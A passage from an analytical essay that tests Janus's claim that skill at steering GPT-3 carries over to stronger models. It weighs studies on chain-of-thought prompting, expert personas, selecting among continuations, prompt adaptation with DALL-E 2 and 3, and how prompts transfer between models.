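Judging where a branch will lead in ten pages is much harder to learn. The user follows one branch and abandons the other four, so they never find out whether another would have been better. A user who expects a branch to become interesting will also work harder on it, which can make the prediction come true. Kahneman and Klein retell a similar story about a physician who was admired for recognising typhoid before patients had symptoms. He examined their tongues by touch without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease he predicted.

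When the model changes, some of the old cues become misleading. Feedback is still quick, so a user can relearn them, but only by checking. Suppose an opening led to a usable continuation 60 per cent of the time with the old model and does so 20 per cent of the time with the new one. A user who generates ten continuations and counts the usable ones can see the difference fairly easily, because the chance of getting three or fewer is 88 per cent at the new rate and 5 per cent at the old. But a user who just takes the best of the ten may never notice how much worse the opening has become, because at least one continuation will still be usable 89 per cent of the time.

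### Can a skilled user know why the skill works?

Premise (2) of Janus's argument is that GPT-3's temporary weaknesses are not the main reason steering works. If the knowledge behind steering is tacit, a person who has it may be wrong about why steering works. Polanyi accepts that a cyclist can ride well with an entirely wrong idea of how she keeps her balance. He also describes an experiment in which people briefly saw nonsense syllables, some of which were followed by an electric shock. They came to expect a shock when they saw those syllables, but when asked to identify them, they picked the wrong ones.

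*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) gives many examples of this kind. In one, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and picked the best. Forty per cent chose the pair on the far right and only 12 per cent the pair on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had affected them. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour by a plausible cause, without having observed the real one.

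Janus made a mild version of the same error. Despite paying very close attention at the time, Janus was nearly convinced, wrongly, that AI Dungeon had switched to a stronger model.

Janus's word is therefore better evidence for what Janus did than for why it worked, though premise (2) could still be true. The premise is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the knowledge is tacit, because the more fully Janus can explain why steering works, the more of that knowledge could go into a guide, and the less anyone would need months of practice to learn it.

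Janus has a good reply, that a person can find out what a skill depends on without being able to describe it. A cook who can't say how she knows when a sauce is ready can hold her nose and see whether she still gets it right. If she doesn't, she has learned that she relies on smell, though she still can't describe the smell. A GPT-3 user can run similar tests, such as choosing continuations at random for an hour to see how much worse the text gets. Switching to a stronger model tests premise (2) most directly, because it removes some of the weaknesses the skill might depend on.

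By 2023, people who had used several models of the GPT-3 era had some evidence of this sort. Janus, for example, had used both davinci, the largest of the original GPT-3 models, and code-davinci-002, a more capable base model from 2022. Janus's complaint that post-trained models give too little variety also implies that the method depends on varied output, which anyone with access to both base and post-trained models could check.

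Reynolds and McDonell's translation scores are the same type of evidence, but about a prompt rather than a person. Replacing OpenAI's format with two labels added 7.6 points on the smaller model and 14.6 on the larger one. The gain roughly doubled on the stronger model, when it should have shrunk if the labels had mainly compensated for a model's lack of ability.

This evidence is not enough to support Janus's conclusion. Janus's six months of intensive use ended before code-davinci-002 existed, and the appendix doesn't record which habits carried over to it. Any improvement could have come from the stronger model rather than the skill. Above all, these models shared many weaknesses, including short memories, a tendency to drift, and unreliability about facts, so even a skill that depended entirely on those weaknesses would have carried over from each model to the next.

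## Which techniques depend on a model's weakness

Premise (2) of Janus's argument is that steering GPT-3 works mostly for reasons other than GPT-3's temporary weaknesses. We can test this for a single technique by asking whether it would still help if one of the model's weaknesses were removed and nothing else changed. If it wouldn't, the technique depends on that weakness.

A technique can depend partly on a model's weakness. If a prompt raises a model's score on some task by 12 points, but would raise it by only 3 without the weakness, then three quarters of the gain depends on the weakness. But a smaller gain on a stronger model doesn't always show that a technique depends on weakness, because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes that the technique could correct. A technique that always fixes half of a model's mistakes adds 20 points if the model starts at 60 per cent, but only 2 if it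 starts at 96.

Researchers compare a model with its successor because, in practice, nobody can remove one weakness from a model without changing anything else. The two models usually differ in size, training data and post-training. Models that let the user switch written reasoning on and off allow a cleaner test, since the weights stay the same.

The test also depends on what counts as a weakness. If lacking information about what a particular user wants is a weakness, then all steering depends on a weakness, and premise (2) is false by definition. The term is more useful if it means lacking an ability that a model could gain without information about the user. Better training can improve a model's arithmetic, but it can't reveal whether someone planning a footbridge is more worried about cost or safety.

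### Missing abilities and missing information

Some GPT-3 techniques made up for a missing ability. GPT-3 processed numbers as tokens, and it was hard to predict where a long number would be split. Branwen reported that another early user, Matt Brockman, tested thousands of examples and found that GPT-3's arithmetic improved several-fold when the numbers contained commas, which split them into groups of at most three digits. Dollar signs helped a bit more. Neither trick helps a model that already adds reliably, so knowing them is of little use now.

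Other techniques supply information that a model can't work out through ability alone. Someone who hires a brilliant engineer to criticise a footbridge plan still has to tell her that the council has fixed the budget and only wants to hear about safety. A brilliant model also needs such information from the user, though it might get it through a clarifying question or infer it from earlier conversations.

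It is harder to tell whether signals of quality depend on a model's weakness. A more powerful base model would need Sabeti's "award winning short story" line at least as much as GPT-3 did, although the line looks like a way of compensating for a poor writer. Most stories on the internet, which GPT-3 learned to continue, have not won awards, and a more powerful base model would predict the rest of a clumsy story more accurately, clumsiness included. This supports Janus's premise, at least for base models. Post-training can make the signal unnecessary by making good writing the default, but that is a different change from making the model more capable.

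The table sorts some common techniques in this way.

| Technique | What it supplies | If the model had the missing ability |
|---|---|---|
| Commas in long numbers | A way round poor arithmetic | Stops helping |
| Deleting nonsense and anachronisms | A check on coherence | Becomes unnecessary |
| Asking for written steps | Room to work before answering | Stops helping if the model writes steps anyway |
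| Solved examples | A pattern to copy, and details of what the user wants | Helps only with details the request leaves out |
| Naming an expert role | A manner, and perhaps a standard of quality | Still affects the manner |
| Stating the purpose or audience | Facts about the user's situation | Still helps |
| Choosing among good continuations | The direction the user prefers | Still helps |

Research on expert roles supports counting them among the mixed cases. *mimeo* (2026) summarises several studies. In one, of 162 personas and four families of models, adding a persona did not reliably improve accuracy. Another, of nine models and 27 tasks, found that expert personas usually helped or made no significant difference. A more recent analysis of 1,140 open-ended questions and 38 roles found that a role made answers read as more expert but less clear. Roles worked best for requests for advice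 and in fields such as medicine and psychology, while plain prompts did better in technology, science, finance and law. Asking a model to act as a doctor can therefore still produce an answer in a doctor's manner, but users shouldn't expect the role to add medical knowledge.

Developers have not always updated their advice to reflect such findings. The results of a study of expert personas, part of the Prompting Science series at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton business school, conflict with guidance from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which encourages users to assign the model a role such as "math teacher" or "tax expert". Lennart Meincke, one of the researchers, said in Penn Today, the university's news site, that people assumed personas would really help when language models first came out, "but it matters less today". This could mean that personas used to help and no longer do,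 or that people overrated them from the start. Personas would depend on a model's weakness only in the first case.

### The two jobs of selection

Janus's main technique was selection, which improved quality when GPT-3's first attempt was poor and let Janus choose a direction when several continuations were good enough to keep.

Users select among a model's outputs to rescue quality and to choose a direction, and only rescuing quality depends on the model's weakness. Without selection, GPT-3's long texts tended to get worse as they went on, because a nonsensical sentence hurt the text after it more than a brilliant one helped. Choosing a direction is useful even with a flawless model, because five excellent comments about a footbridge can raise five different objections, and the user may want only one of them.

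We can roughly estimate how much of the work each job took. Let *a* be the share of continuations good enough to keep, and *d* the share of those that go in the direction the user wants. The user then reads 1/(*a* × *d*) continuations on average to find a suitable one. Branwen estimated that, with a well-tuned prompt, about one GPT-3 sample in five was good, or perhaps one in three. If *a* is one in five and *d* is one in four, the user reads 20 continuations. With a model whose continuations are all good, the user reads 4. The weaker model's flaws therefore account for 16 of the 20, but the user still has to make the same choice of direction with either model.

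This example shows that Janus's premise depends on how "mostly" is measured. Selection here depended mostly on GPT-3's weakness if we measure the time the user spent, but hardly at all if we measure how much the user's choices influenced the direction of the text.

Janus's numbers suggest that much of the effort went into finding continuations of good enough quality. If one continuation in three was good enough to keep, as Branwen estimated, Janus's average of fewer than five means that *d* must have been above 0.6, so most of the good continuations went in an acceptable direction. However, Branwen's estimate may not apply to Janus's short passages, which GPT-3 probably got right more often than whole pieces. Direction may also have mattered most on the occasions when Janus read 100 continuations.

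Selection is also only one way of choosing a direction. A user who knows that the objection should be about repainting can type that, and a model that follows instructions well will usually comply. Selection is more useful when the user can recognise the right direction but couldn't have described it beforehand, as was often the case for Janus. In such cases, the user still needs to choose when working with a stronger model, as long as its continuations differ enough to offer a real choice.

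### Why writing out steps helped

Chain-of-thought prompting is harder to classify. It worked because a model like GPT-3 does a fixed amount of computation for each token, passing the text through the same stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). If the model has to answer immediately, it has only one pass to work out how the answer begins.

The answer to 347 × 86 is 29,842, and even its first digits depend on the whole multiplication. A model that writes steps can first produce 347 × 80 = 27,760, then 347 × 6 = 2,082, and then add the two. Each step is easier than the whole problem, and the intermediate results become part of the text, where the model can use them in later passes. The steps therefore have to come before the answer. A model that states an answer first will tend to write steps that justify it, whether or not it is right.

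Writing out steps helps models of middling ability most, because weaker models get too many steps wrong and stronger ones can often answer without them. Suppose a problem takes three steps, and the model gets each one right with probability *r*, independently of the others. It then solves the problem with probability *r*³, which is 73 per cent if *r* is 0.9 but only 12.5 per cent if *r* is 0.5. A model that solves 20 per cent of such problems without steps would therefore do much better with them if *r* is 0.9, and worse if *r* is 0.5. A model that already solves 97 per cent would gain nothing even if *r* were 0.99, since 0.99³ is also about 97 per cent.

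GPT-3 sometimes failed even when told to work in steps. One early user asked it for f(f(3)), where f(x) = x × x, and added "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." GPT-3 correctly worked out that f(3) is 9, but then answered 27 instead of 81. In the first paper on chain-of-thought prompting, published in 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues reported that the technique helped only models of about 100 billion parameters. Smaller models produced "fluent but illogical chains of thought" and did worse than with ordinary prompts (quoted in *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness*, 2026). Chain-of-thought prompting therefore depended on an ability as well as a weakness, and it became more useful as models improved, until they no longer needed it.

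Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting became largely redundant when developers trained models to write out their reasoning steps without being asked. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) suggests that telling these models how to reason may even conflict with their default reasoning.

Better evidence comes from a large comparison by Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*. They tested eight prompting techniques on about 4,300 multiple-choice questions from ten sets, in subjects including medicine, physics and mathematics. They used 27 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting, and made 480,927 evaluations, including some with a plain prompt that asked only for the letter of the answer.

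On eight configurations without built-in reasoning, the plain prompt got 48.3 per cent of the questions right, and five techniques improved on it:

| Technique | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Having the model invent similar questions first | 4.69 |
| Gathering information, then making a plan | 4.61 |
| Thinking step by step | 4.41 |
| Thinking step by step as a reliability engineer | 4.25 |
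| Thinking step by step by induction | 3.92 |

All five gains were statistically significant, but the differences between them were not. Choosing the best of the five instead of picking one at random would have raised accuracy by less than one point. In all five, the model reasons in writing before it answers. Writing alone doesn't seem to be enough, since having the model produce a background document first lowered accuracy by 2.95 points.

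On four configurations with built-in reasoning, none of the five techniques changed accuracy by more than 0.51 points, and none of the changes was significant. Most of the benefit seems to disappear once the model reasons without being asked, which is what we would expect if the techniques depended on the weakness. But the two groups consist of different models, so other differences between them could have contributed.

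Preet and colleagues also switched reasoning on and off within the same model. Switching it on added 12.74 points for GPT-5.4 but only 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4. Raising the reasoning limit eightfold added only 0.48 to 2.10 points. They did not combine the switch with the prompting techniques, so nobody knows how much "think step by step" would add to GPT-5.4 with its reasoning off. Measuring this would be a nearly exact test of whether the technique depends on the model's weakness.

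### What this means for Janus's claim

Chain-of-thought prompting addresses two limitations. Models do a fixed amount of computation per token, so they benefit from writing before they answer, and earlier models often did not do this unless prompted. Reasoning models still have the first limitation, but they write out their reasoning unprompted. When Preet and colleagues gave GPT-5 questions without requesting reasoning, it still reasoned on 18.2 per cent of them.

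The insight Janus wrote about in 2020 is still correct and can still be useful. For example, it explains why a program that makes a model give its verdict before its reasons may get worse verdicts. But the instruction "think step by step" now adds little or nothing on many tasks, so this part of a GPT-3 user's technique depended on a temporary weakness.

This is only weak evidence against premise (2), because Janus did not offer chain-of-thought prompting as an example of tacit knowledge. The insight can be explained in a paragraph that anyone can read. Early users had an advantage until papers, and then training, spread the benefit to everyone, including people who had never used GPT-3. An insight can survive in this way without giving the person who had it first a lasting advantage.

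However, reasoning models haven't made every elaborate prompt pointless. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, Schepanowski and Ling (2025) tested four models on the 8-puzzle, where a player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three grid until they are in order. The models could not use code or other tools. Each model tried the same 50 puzzles with each of three prompts. One prompt gave only the rules, another added three puzzles worked step by step, and a third showed those same three puzzles solved with an explicit search method.

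GPT-5-Thinking, a reasoning model, solved about 8 per cent of the 50 puzzles with the rules alone, 22 per cent with the step-by-step solutions, and 30 per cent with the search method. GPT-5-mini also solved 8 per cent with the rules alone, but with either elaborate prompt it did worse and more often gave up or asked for clarification. Gemini-2.5-Pro solved one puzzle with the rules alone and none with the other prompts, a difference far too small to show that those prompts did harm. Llama 3.1 8B solved none with any prompt.

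GPT-5-Thinking could reason without being asked, but it reasoned poorly on this task, and the examples gave it a better method. The technique still made up for a weakness, but a different one from GPT-3's. GPT-5-mini started from the same score but could not use the examples. The stronger model benefited more, as in the first chain-of-thought experiments.

Making up for a model's obvious weakness doesn't always work, because the model may have others. Many attempts failed because the model made an illegal move, so Schepanowski and Ling listed the legal moves and had the models choose one at a time. No model solved any puzzles this way. The models went in loops or made moves that brought them no closer to the goal.

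### Do the same techniques help newer models less?

If prompting techniques mostly made up for weaknesses, they should help each new generation of models less. Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, tested this on programming tasks. They paired three older models with newer ones from the same developers, and asked each model to write 218 Python functions. A plain request served as the baseline for four other prompts:

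- *Examples* added two samples of the input and the correct output.
- *Steps* told the model to think carefully and explain its answer step by step.
- *Contrast* added correct explanations and deliberately scrambled ones to the instruction to work in steps.
- *Code steps* told the model to express all its reasoning as code.

Running each prompt three times on six models produced 19,620 answers. Rudyk and her colleagues then tested whether the functions worked. They dropped 23 tasks because they couldn't get usable code from every answer, which left 195 tasks. The table gives the average number of functions that worked with the plain request, and how many more or fewer worked with each of the other prompts.

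| Model | Plain request | Examples | Steps | Contrast | Code steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 81.7 | +8.3 | −1.0 | +6.7 | −6.0 |
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | +2.3 | −1.7 | +7.7 | −2.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | 72.0 | −4.0 | −2.3 | −3.7 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.7 | +1.7 | −1.0 | +4.7 | −1.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 67.7 | +7.3 | +6.7 | +4.3 | +5.3 |
| Mistral-Large | 79.3 | +9.3 | −3.0 | +9.7 | −3.3 |

Rudyk and colleagues conclude that whether a prompting technique keeps helping as models improve depends on the model family. They think newer GPT models already do much of what structured prompts used to add, while the newer Qwen model still benefits from such prompts.

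The results for the two Mistral models come closest to the pattern expected from sorting the techniques. Telling the models to work in steps helped the smaller one and, if anything, hurt the larger one, while examples helped both. That makes sense if examples also supply missing information, such as how a function should handle an unusual input its description doesn't mention. But Mistral-Large has about 123 billion parameters and Mistral-7B about 7 billion, so the comparison is as much between sizes as between generations.

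The results for the two GPT models give less support to the idea that the newer model has absorbed the techniques. Examples helped GPT-4o less than GPT-3.5-Turbo, but the contrasting explanations helped GPT-4o slightly more, and telling the model to work in steps had not helped even GPT-3.5-Turbo. With the plain request, GPT-4o solved only one more function than GPT-3.5-Turbo. By that measure it was hardly better at the task, so greater ability can't easily explain why examples helped it less.

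Many of the differences are also too small to rule out chance. A change of two or three functions out of 195 could easily be random, and the study reports no significance tests. Khojah and colleagues, who created the benchmark, found that GPT-4o solved 47.7 per cent of the same 195 tasks when given the plain request. In the new study it solved 42.3 per cent. This gap between two runs of the same experiment is larger than most of the effects in the table.

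The data also allow a small test of selection for quality. If a user always picked a working function from three attempts when there was one, the success rate would rise by 6.0 percentage points for Qwen2.5 and 3.9 for Mistral-7B, but only 1.1 for GPT-4o. The gain was also only 1.1 points for Qwen2, the weakest of the six models, so the results don't clearly show that stronger models benefit less from selection. All the models ran at a low temperature, which makes repeated attempts more alike and so limits how much selection can help.

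A technique can also become harmful. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) compared prompts on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. One prompt asked the model to think step by step. A stricter one called the model "a pure mathematical reasoning engine" and told it to use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, not common sense or outside knowledge.

One problem shows how the strict rules could help. Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of guests don't turn up. She invites 16 friends, and each bag costs $2, so the intended answer is $24 for 12 bags. GPT-4o, thinking step by step, calculated that only 12 guests would come, multiplied by 0.75 again, and answered $18. With the strict rules, it followed the wording literally and answered $24.

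GPT-4o got 97 of 100 problems right with the strict prompt and 93 with the step-by-step one. On the 1,317 problems Khan gave GPT-5, the step-by-step prompt did better, with 96.4 per cent right compared with 94.0 per cent for the strict one. Khan calls this a "Prompting Inversion" and argues that rules that had helped GPT-4o avoid mistakes made GPT-5 read problems too literally.

This explanation is plausible. Many problems require some common sense, so a rule against using it makes the model worse at solving them. The rule may still help overall while the model's common sense often misleads it, but once the model's judgement improves, the rule only does harm. An experienced user who keeps adding such rules from habit could then get worse results than a beginner who just asks the question.

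The evidence for the inversion is weak, though. The strict prompt's advantage on GPT-4o comes from four problems that the model solved with that prompt but not with the other. If the results differed only on those four, a split that lopsided would occur by chance one time in eight. The GPT-5 difference of 31 problems is harder to attribute to chance, but it isn't clear which model Khan tested. Khan calls it a preview version dated October 2024, long before OpenAI released GPT-5. Khan also reports running it at a temperature of 0, but Schepanowski and Ling found that the GPT-5 models accept only a temperature of 1.

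### What fixed prompts can't test

These studies tested every model with the same few prompts, and developers have since replaced most of those models. All four used tasks that a program could mark as right or wrong, unlike most of what Janus did with GPT-3.

An average over many questions can also hide what a skilled user contributes. Suppose that adding solved examples raises the chance of a correct answer by 10 percentage points on half of a test's questions and lowers it by 10 on the other half. A study that measured only the average would find no effect. But a user who could tell the two halves apart would add examples only where they help, and gain 5 points on average. This skill could remain valuable long after the technique stopped helping on average.

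*Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), the first report in Wharton's series, found that small changes in the prompt, or in how researchers score the answers, can greatly change how well the same model appears to perform. But it's unclear whether people can learn to predict which changes to a prompt will help. If they can't, trying several versions will work better than intuition, even after months of practice.

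The evidence that techniques fade is strongest for those that can be written down as rules, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning or putting commas in numbers. None of these experiments involved a person reading continuations and choosing which to keep.

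## Whether the prompt carries over or the ability to write it

Testing a fixed prompt can't show the effect of prompt adaptation, the changes a person makes to a prompt after seeing how a particular model behaves. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the benefit of a better model depends on these changes. They ran their experiment in December 2023 with two of OpenAI's image generators, DALL-E 2 and its more capable successor, DALL-E 3.

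Each participant saw a target picture and had 25 minutes to reproduce it as closely as possible by writing at least ten prompts. The 15 targets included business illustrations, graphic designs and photographs of buildings. Everyone earned $4, and those whose best image ranked in the top fifth earned another $8. Of 2,059 people recruited online, 1,893 met the conditions for inclusion. Each participant was randomly assigned DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 silently rewriting every prompt first, which was how OpenAI normally offered the model. Participants didn't know which version they had.

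The researchers scored each prompt by generating ten images from it and comparing each one with the target. They made the comparison using CLIP, a neural network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, so that similar pictures get similar lists. The score was the ten images' average similarity to the target, with 1 as a perfect match.

People using DALL-E 3 without the rewriting scored 0.0164 higher on average than people using DALL-E 2, a modest gain of about a fifth of a standard deviation. Their prompts were also 24 per cent longer, with the same proportion of nouns and adjectives, so the extra words were probably description rather than padding. For a target showing a woman with a shopping basket, one of the closer copies came from a prompt listing her blond hair, surgical mask, black gloves, white T-shirt and red basket. A poorer copy came from a prompt for a stock photo of a woman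 with groceries during the pandemic.

### Replaying old prompts on the new model

The higher scores could have come from the better model, the longer prompts, or both. To separate these, Jahani and colleagues later ran the prompts from each group through both models. The table shows how each combination scored compared with DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 2.

| Prompts written by users of | Images made by | Difference in similarity |
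|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 2 | 0 |
| DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 3 | +0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 3 | +0.0164 |
| DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 2 | +0.0020 |

Prompts written for DALL-E 2 did better on DALL-E 3, but this accounted for only 51 per cent of the full gain. The other 49 per cent came from prompts that people had adapted to DALL-E 3. The advantage of the adapted prompts depended on the model. On DALL-E 2 they did no better than the old ones (the difference of 0.0020 could easily be chance), because that model couldn't make use of the extra detail.

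The even split is a loose estimate. Based on the reported significance level, adaptation could plausibly have contributed anywhere from about 0.001 to 0.015, or from a small part of the gain to nearly all of it. Adaptation accounted for 45 per cent of the gain on a different measure of similarity, and for 56 per cent when the researchers adjusted scores for each picture's difficulty.

Scores rose by about 0.001 per attempt with DALL-E 2 and 0.002 with DALL-E 3. They dipped on the second attempt because many people wrote prompts that referred back to their first one, although they had been told in the instructions that the model had no memory. The page looked like ChatGPT, which does remember earlier messages in a conversation, so this may have been negative transfer, where a habit from one tool hurts performance with another. If so, it did little lasting harm, since most people had stopped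 referring back to earlier prompts by the third attempt.

None of this directly tests Janus's prediction. Nobody in the experiment moved from one model to the other, so the results show how people adapt to a model but not whether practice on its predecessor, DALL-E 2, helps them adapt. The experiment also tested image generation rather than text, and Jahani and colleagues don't describe any participants as expert prompt writers.

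The speed of adaptation counts somewhat against practising early. The median participant finished the whole task, including a survey, in 22 minutes. If ordinary people can learn to get much more out of a new model in that time, months of practice on the old one may save them very little time. But the experiment included nobody with Janus's experience, and someone like that might have adapted much further.

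### Why automatic rewriting made things worse

A model that rewrites prompts well could make a user's skill unnecessary. In this experiment, GPT-4's rewriting cut the DALL-E 3 users' advantage over the DALL-E 2 users by 58 per cent, to only 0.0069. GPT-4 often added irrelevant details or changed what the participant meant.

Rewriting may do even more harm than measured, because GPT-4 also changed some prompts in the comparison group. OpenAI offered no way to switch the rewriting off, so the researchers put a hidden instruction before each prompt in that group telling GPT-4 to leave it unchanged. GPT-4 still altered 59 per cent of them, though usually by less.

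GPT-4 was at a serious disadvantage because it couldn't see the target. In a separate test, the researchers showed each target to GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, and asked it to write a prompt. On the picture that participants found easiest, they averaged 0.892 and GPT-4V's prompts scored 0.944. On the hardest, participants averaged 0.669 and GPT-4V averaged at least 0.734, because that was its lowest average for any picture. Both differences are several times larger than the gain from upgrading the model. The human averages include people's first, clumsy attempts, so the best participants may have done as well as GPT-4V.

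The rewriter therefore failed mainly because it lacked information. A user who has the picture can give it to the model. Janus often didn't know what a text should become until a good continuation appeared, and so could rarely give the model a target in this way. In such cases, even a rewriter that is good at writing prompts has to guess what the user wants.

### Do skilled users gain less from a better model?

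Jahani and colleagues also ranked the scores within each group and found that the better model helped weaker performers more. Their fitted line gives a total gain of 0.0224 at the lowest rank. The line matches the average gain only if ranks run from 0 to 100, which would make the gain at the highest rank about 0.011.

They split this result into the same two parts as before. The gain from the model itself fell significantly as rank rose, while the gain from adaptation showed no statistically significant decline, and they concluded that people at all levels of skill benefit from adapting. But the two estimated declines were almost the same (0.000059 per rank for the model and 0.000056 for adaptation). The estimate for adaptation was twice as uncertain because it comes from comparing different people, so the data are compatible both with adaptation helping everyone equally and with it helping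 weaker performers more.

These ranks don't measure skill as a lasting trait either. The researchers ranked people again for each picture, each attempt and each replay, so someone near the top on DALL-E 2 could rank in the middle when the same prompt ran on DALL-E 3. The analysis compares the best results on one model with the best results on another, without checking whether the same people produced them.

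### How skill can carry over and still matter less

The study also offers a simple mathematical model of why skill might matter less as AI systems improve. Let θ be the system's capacity, s the user's skill and x the effort they put in. The quality of the result is

Q = 1 − e^(−θsx)

Quality rises with all three but never exceeds 1, a perfect copy. Each unit of effort costs k, and the user stops when another unit would cost more than it adds. This happens when θs × e^(−θsx) = k, which means that e^(−θsx) equals k/(θs). The quality the user ends up with is therefore

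Q* = 1 − k/(θs)

Suppose k is 0.05, and compare a user whose skill is 0.5 with one whose skill is 1.

| | Weak system (θ = 0.3) | Strong system (θ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality with skill 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Quality with skill 1 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Gap between the users | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Effort with skill 0.5 | 7.3 | 4.9 |
| Effort with skill 1 | 6.0 | 3.2 |

The formula gives each user the same skill, s, with both systems, so it assumes that skill carries over perfectly and can't show that it does. Even under this assumption, the gap between the two users' results shrinks by two thirds with the strong system, because both are close to the maximum. Janus could therefore be right that the skill carries over, even if it makes much less difference than before.

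The last two rows of the table contradict a statement in the paper. Jahani and colleagues write that users put in more effort as capacity increases, but by their own formula the best level of effort is

x* = ln(θs/k) / (θs)

The optimal effort rises with capacity only while θs is less than e × k, or about 0.136 when k is 0.05, and falls after that. Quality at the turning point is 1 − 1/e, or 63 per cent, so a user whose results are already better than that should put in less effort when the system improves.

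The formula therefore often predicts the opposite of what the experiment found about adaptation. If the more skilled user in the example kept putting in 6.0 units of effort after the upgrade, quality would reach 0.995, but the user cuts back to 3.2 units and gets 0.944. Adapting to the better system lowers quality by 0.05, though the user is better off overall because they save effort. In the experiment, adaptation raised quality. The results probably differ because adaptation in the formula means doing more or less of one thing, whereas the participants changed what they wrote, adding details that only DALL-E 3 could use.

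The gap shrinks even without this mistake, but that result depends on quality having a maximum. Suppose instead that quality is θs√x, which can grow without limit, though there is no particular reason to believe this formula either. With the same cost of effort, the user's final quality is (θs)²/(2k). The gap between the two users is then 0.675 on the weak system and 6.075 on the strong one, so tripling the system's capacity makes the gap nine times as large.

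There is an obvious limit to how well someone can copy a picture or translate a sentence. It is much less clear that a short story or a research idea has such a limit, because a stronger model could let a skilled user write something that neither could have written before. Janus wanted to use later models for alignment research, which is mostly open-ended, but some of that work has a limit too. A proof is either valid or not, and if most users can get a valid proof by asking for one, skill at asking no longer helps.

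A small gap near the ceiling can also matter. In the original formula, the shortfall from perfection is k/(θs), so a user with half the skill always has twice the shortfall. If quality is the chance of getting a calculation right, the less skilled user of the strong system gets 1 in 9 calculations wrong and the more skilled user gets 1 in 18 wrong. Someone designing a footbridge would still have good reason to prefer the more skilled user.

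### Prompts that a program found on another model

Researchers can also have a program search for a good prompt, which removes differences between people from the comparison. *GEPA* (2025) describes a program that tries a prompt on a few tasks and shows a language model the answers, with feedback. The model rewrites the prompt, and the program keeps the new version if it scores better.

The researchers tested the program on six sets of tasks, including maths problems and questions that require information from several documents. GPT-4.1 Mini averaged 53.0 points with the original prompts, 62.0 with prompts the program found using Qwen3-8B, a weaker model from another developer, and 65.2 with prompts found using GPT-4.1 Mini itself. The weaker model's prompts therefore produced about three quarters of the gain that GPT-4.1 Mini's own prompts did. However, half of the 9-point gain from the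 weaker model's prompts came from one set, the questions about several documents, where the score rose from 38.0 to 65.7.

*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports a much less encouraging result with prompts from the same kind of search. It tested the best prompt for each of 11 models on the other ten, which had to judge whether a statement follows from a passage. Accuracy was on average 1.4 per cent lower than with each model's ordinary prompt.

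The content of the prompts may explain the difference. *GEPA* notes that its prompts often consisted of detailed instructions for the task, and such instructions can help any model able to follow them. Judging whether a statement follows from a passage needs little explanation, so a search for better prompts can do little except correct the mistakes one model tends to make. Those corrections don't help a model that makes different mistakes.

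*A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* supports this explanation with tests on 128,000 labelled examples. Instructions about the meaning of a task carried over reliably between models, while those about output format often needed changes. *PromptEvolver* (2026) found something similar for recreating a given picture, the task Jahani's participants had. Prompts that a program had evolved on one image generator kept their advantage on two others, presumably because a good description of a picture depends mostly on the picture.

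Tailoring a prompt too closely to one model makes it less likely to work on others. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut the solved examples in prompts to the minimum one model needed, then ran each shortened prompt on five other models. One prompt, shortened for a model with 32 billion parameters, failed on all five.

It also matters whether a prompt moves to a stronger or a weaker model. *PromptBridge* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) searched for the best prompt for each of several models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and then swapped the prompts. GPT-5 solved 99.4 per cent of the problems with its own prompt and 97.0 per cent with the one for Llama 3.1 70B, an older and weaker model. Llama solved 79.5 per cent with its own prompt and 68.7 per cent with GPT-5's. Using the other model's prompt therefore lowered GPT-5's score by 2.4 points and Llama's by 10.8.

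A ceiling effect partly explains this seemingly good news for people who practise on weak models, since GPT-5 had few points to lose. GPT-5 failed one problem with its own prompt and five with Llama's. The borrowed prompt increased failures by a larger ratio for GPT-5 than for Llama, but a difference of four problems is too small to support much of a conclusion.

Wang and colleagues also replayed a GPT-4o prompt on o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, using five sets of programming problems. GPT-4o averaged 45.1 per cent. o3 averaged 63.5 per cent with the same prompt and 69.8 per cent with prompts found specifically for it. The better model accounts for about three quarters of the total gain, compared with half in the picture experiment. The share that depends on adapting the prompt evidently varies with the task and the pair of models.

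They then tried to automate the adaptation. GPT-5 compared prompts that worked well on GPT-4o with prompts that worked well on o3 for the same tasks, wrote a description of how they differed, and used it to rewrite prompts for new tasks. This raised o3's average to 69.0 per cent, achieving nearly nine tenths of the improvement that came from searching for new prompts directly. At least for programming tasks, it seems that much of what someone needs to know about the difference between two models can be put into words. Collins would call this relational tacit knowledge.

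### Programs that learned to write prompts

Even the best evidence about prompts doesn't show whether the *ability* to write them carries over. Two studies come closer to answering this by training one model to write prompts for another.

*Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) trained a model to write prompts for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-sized Google model. Without further training, the prompt writer raised the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate on bracket-matching puzzles from 72.5 to 80 per cent. This resembles what Janus predicted for people.

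But Flash reached 91 per cent with the same prompt writer, so the weaker model did better than the stronger one. Some of what the prompt writer had learned was probably specific to Flash, and further practice with Pro might have helped a good deal. The study covers one type of puzzle and two models from the same developer, plus a smaller one that improved by 5 points.

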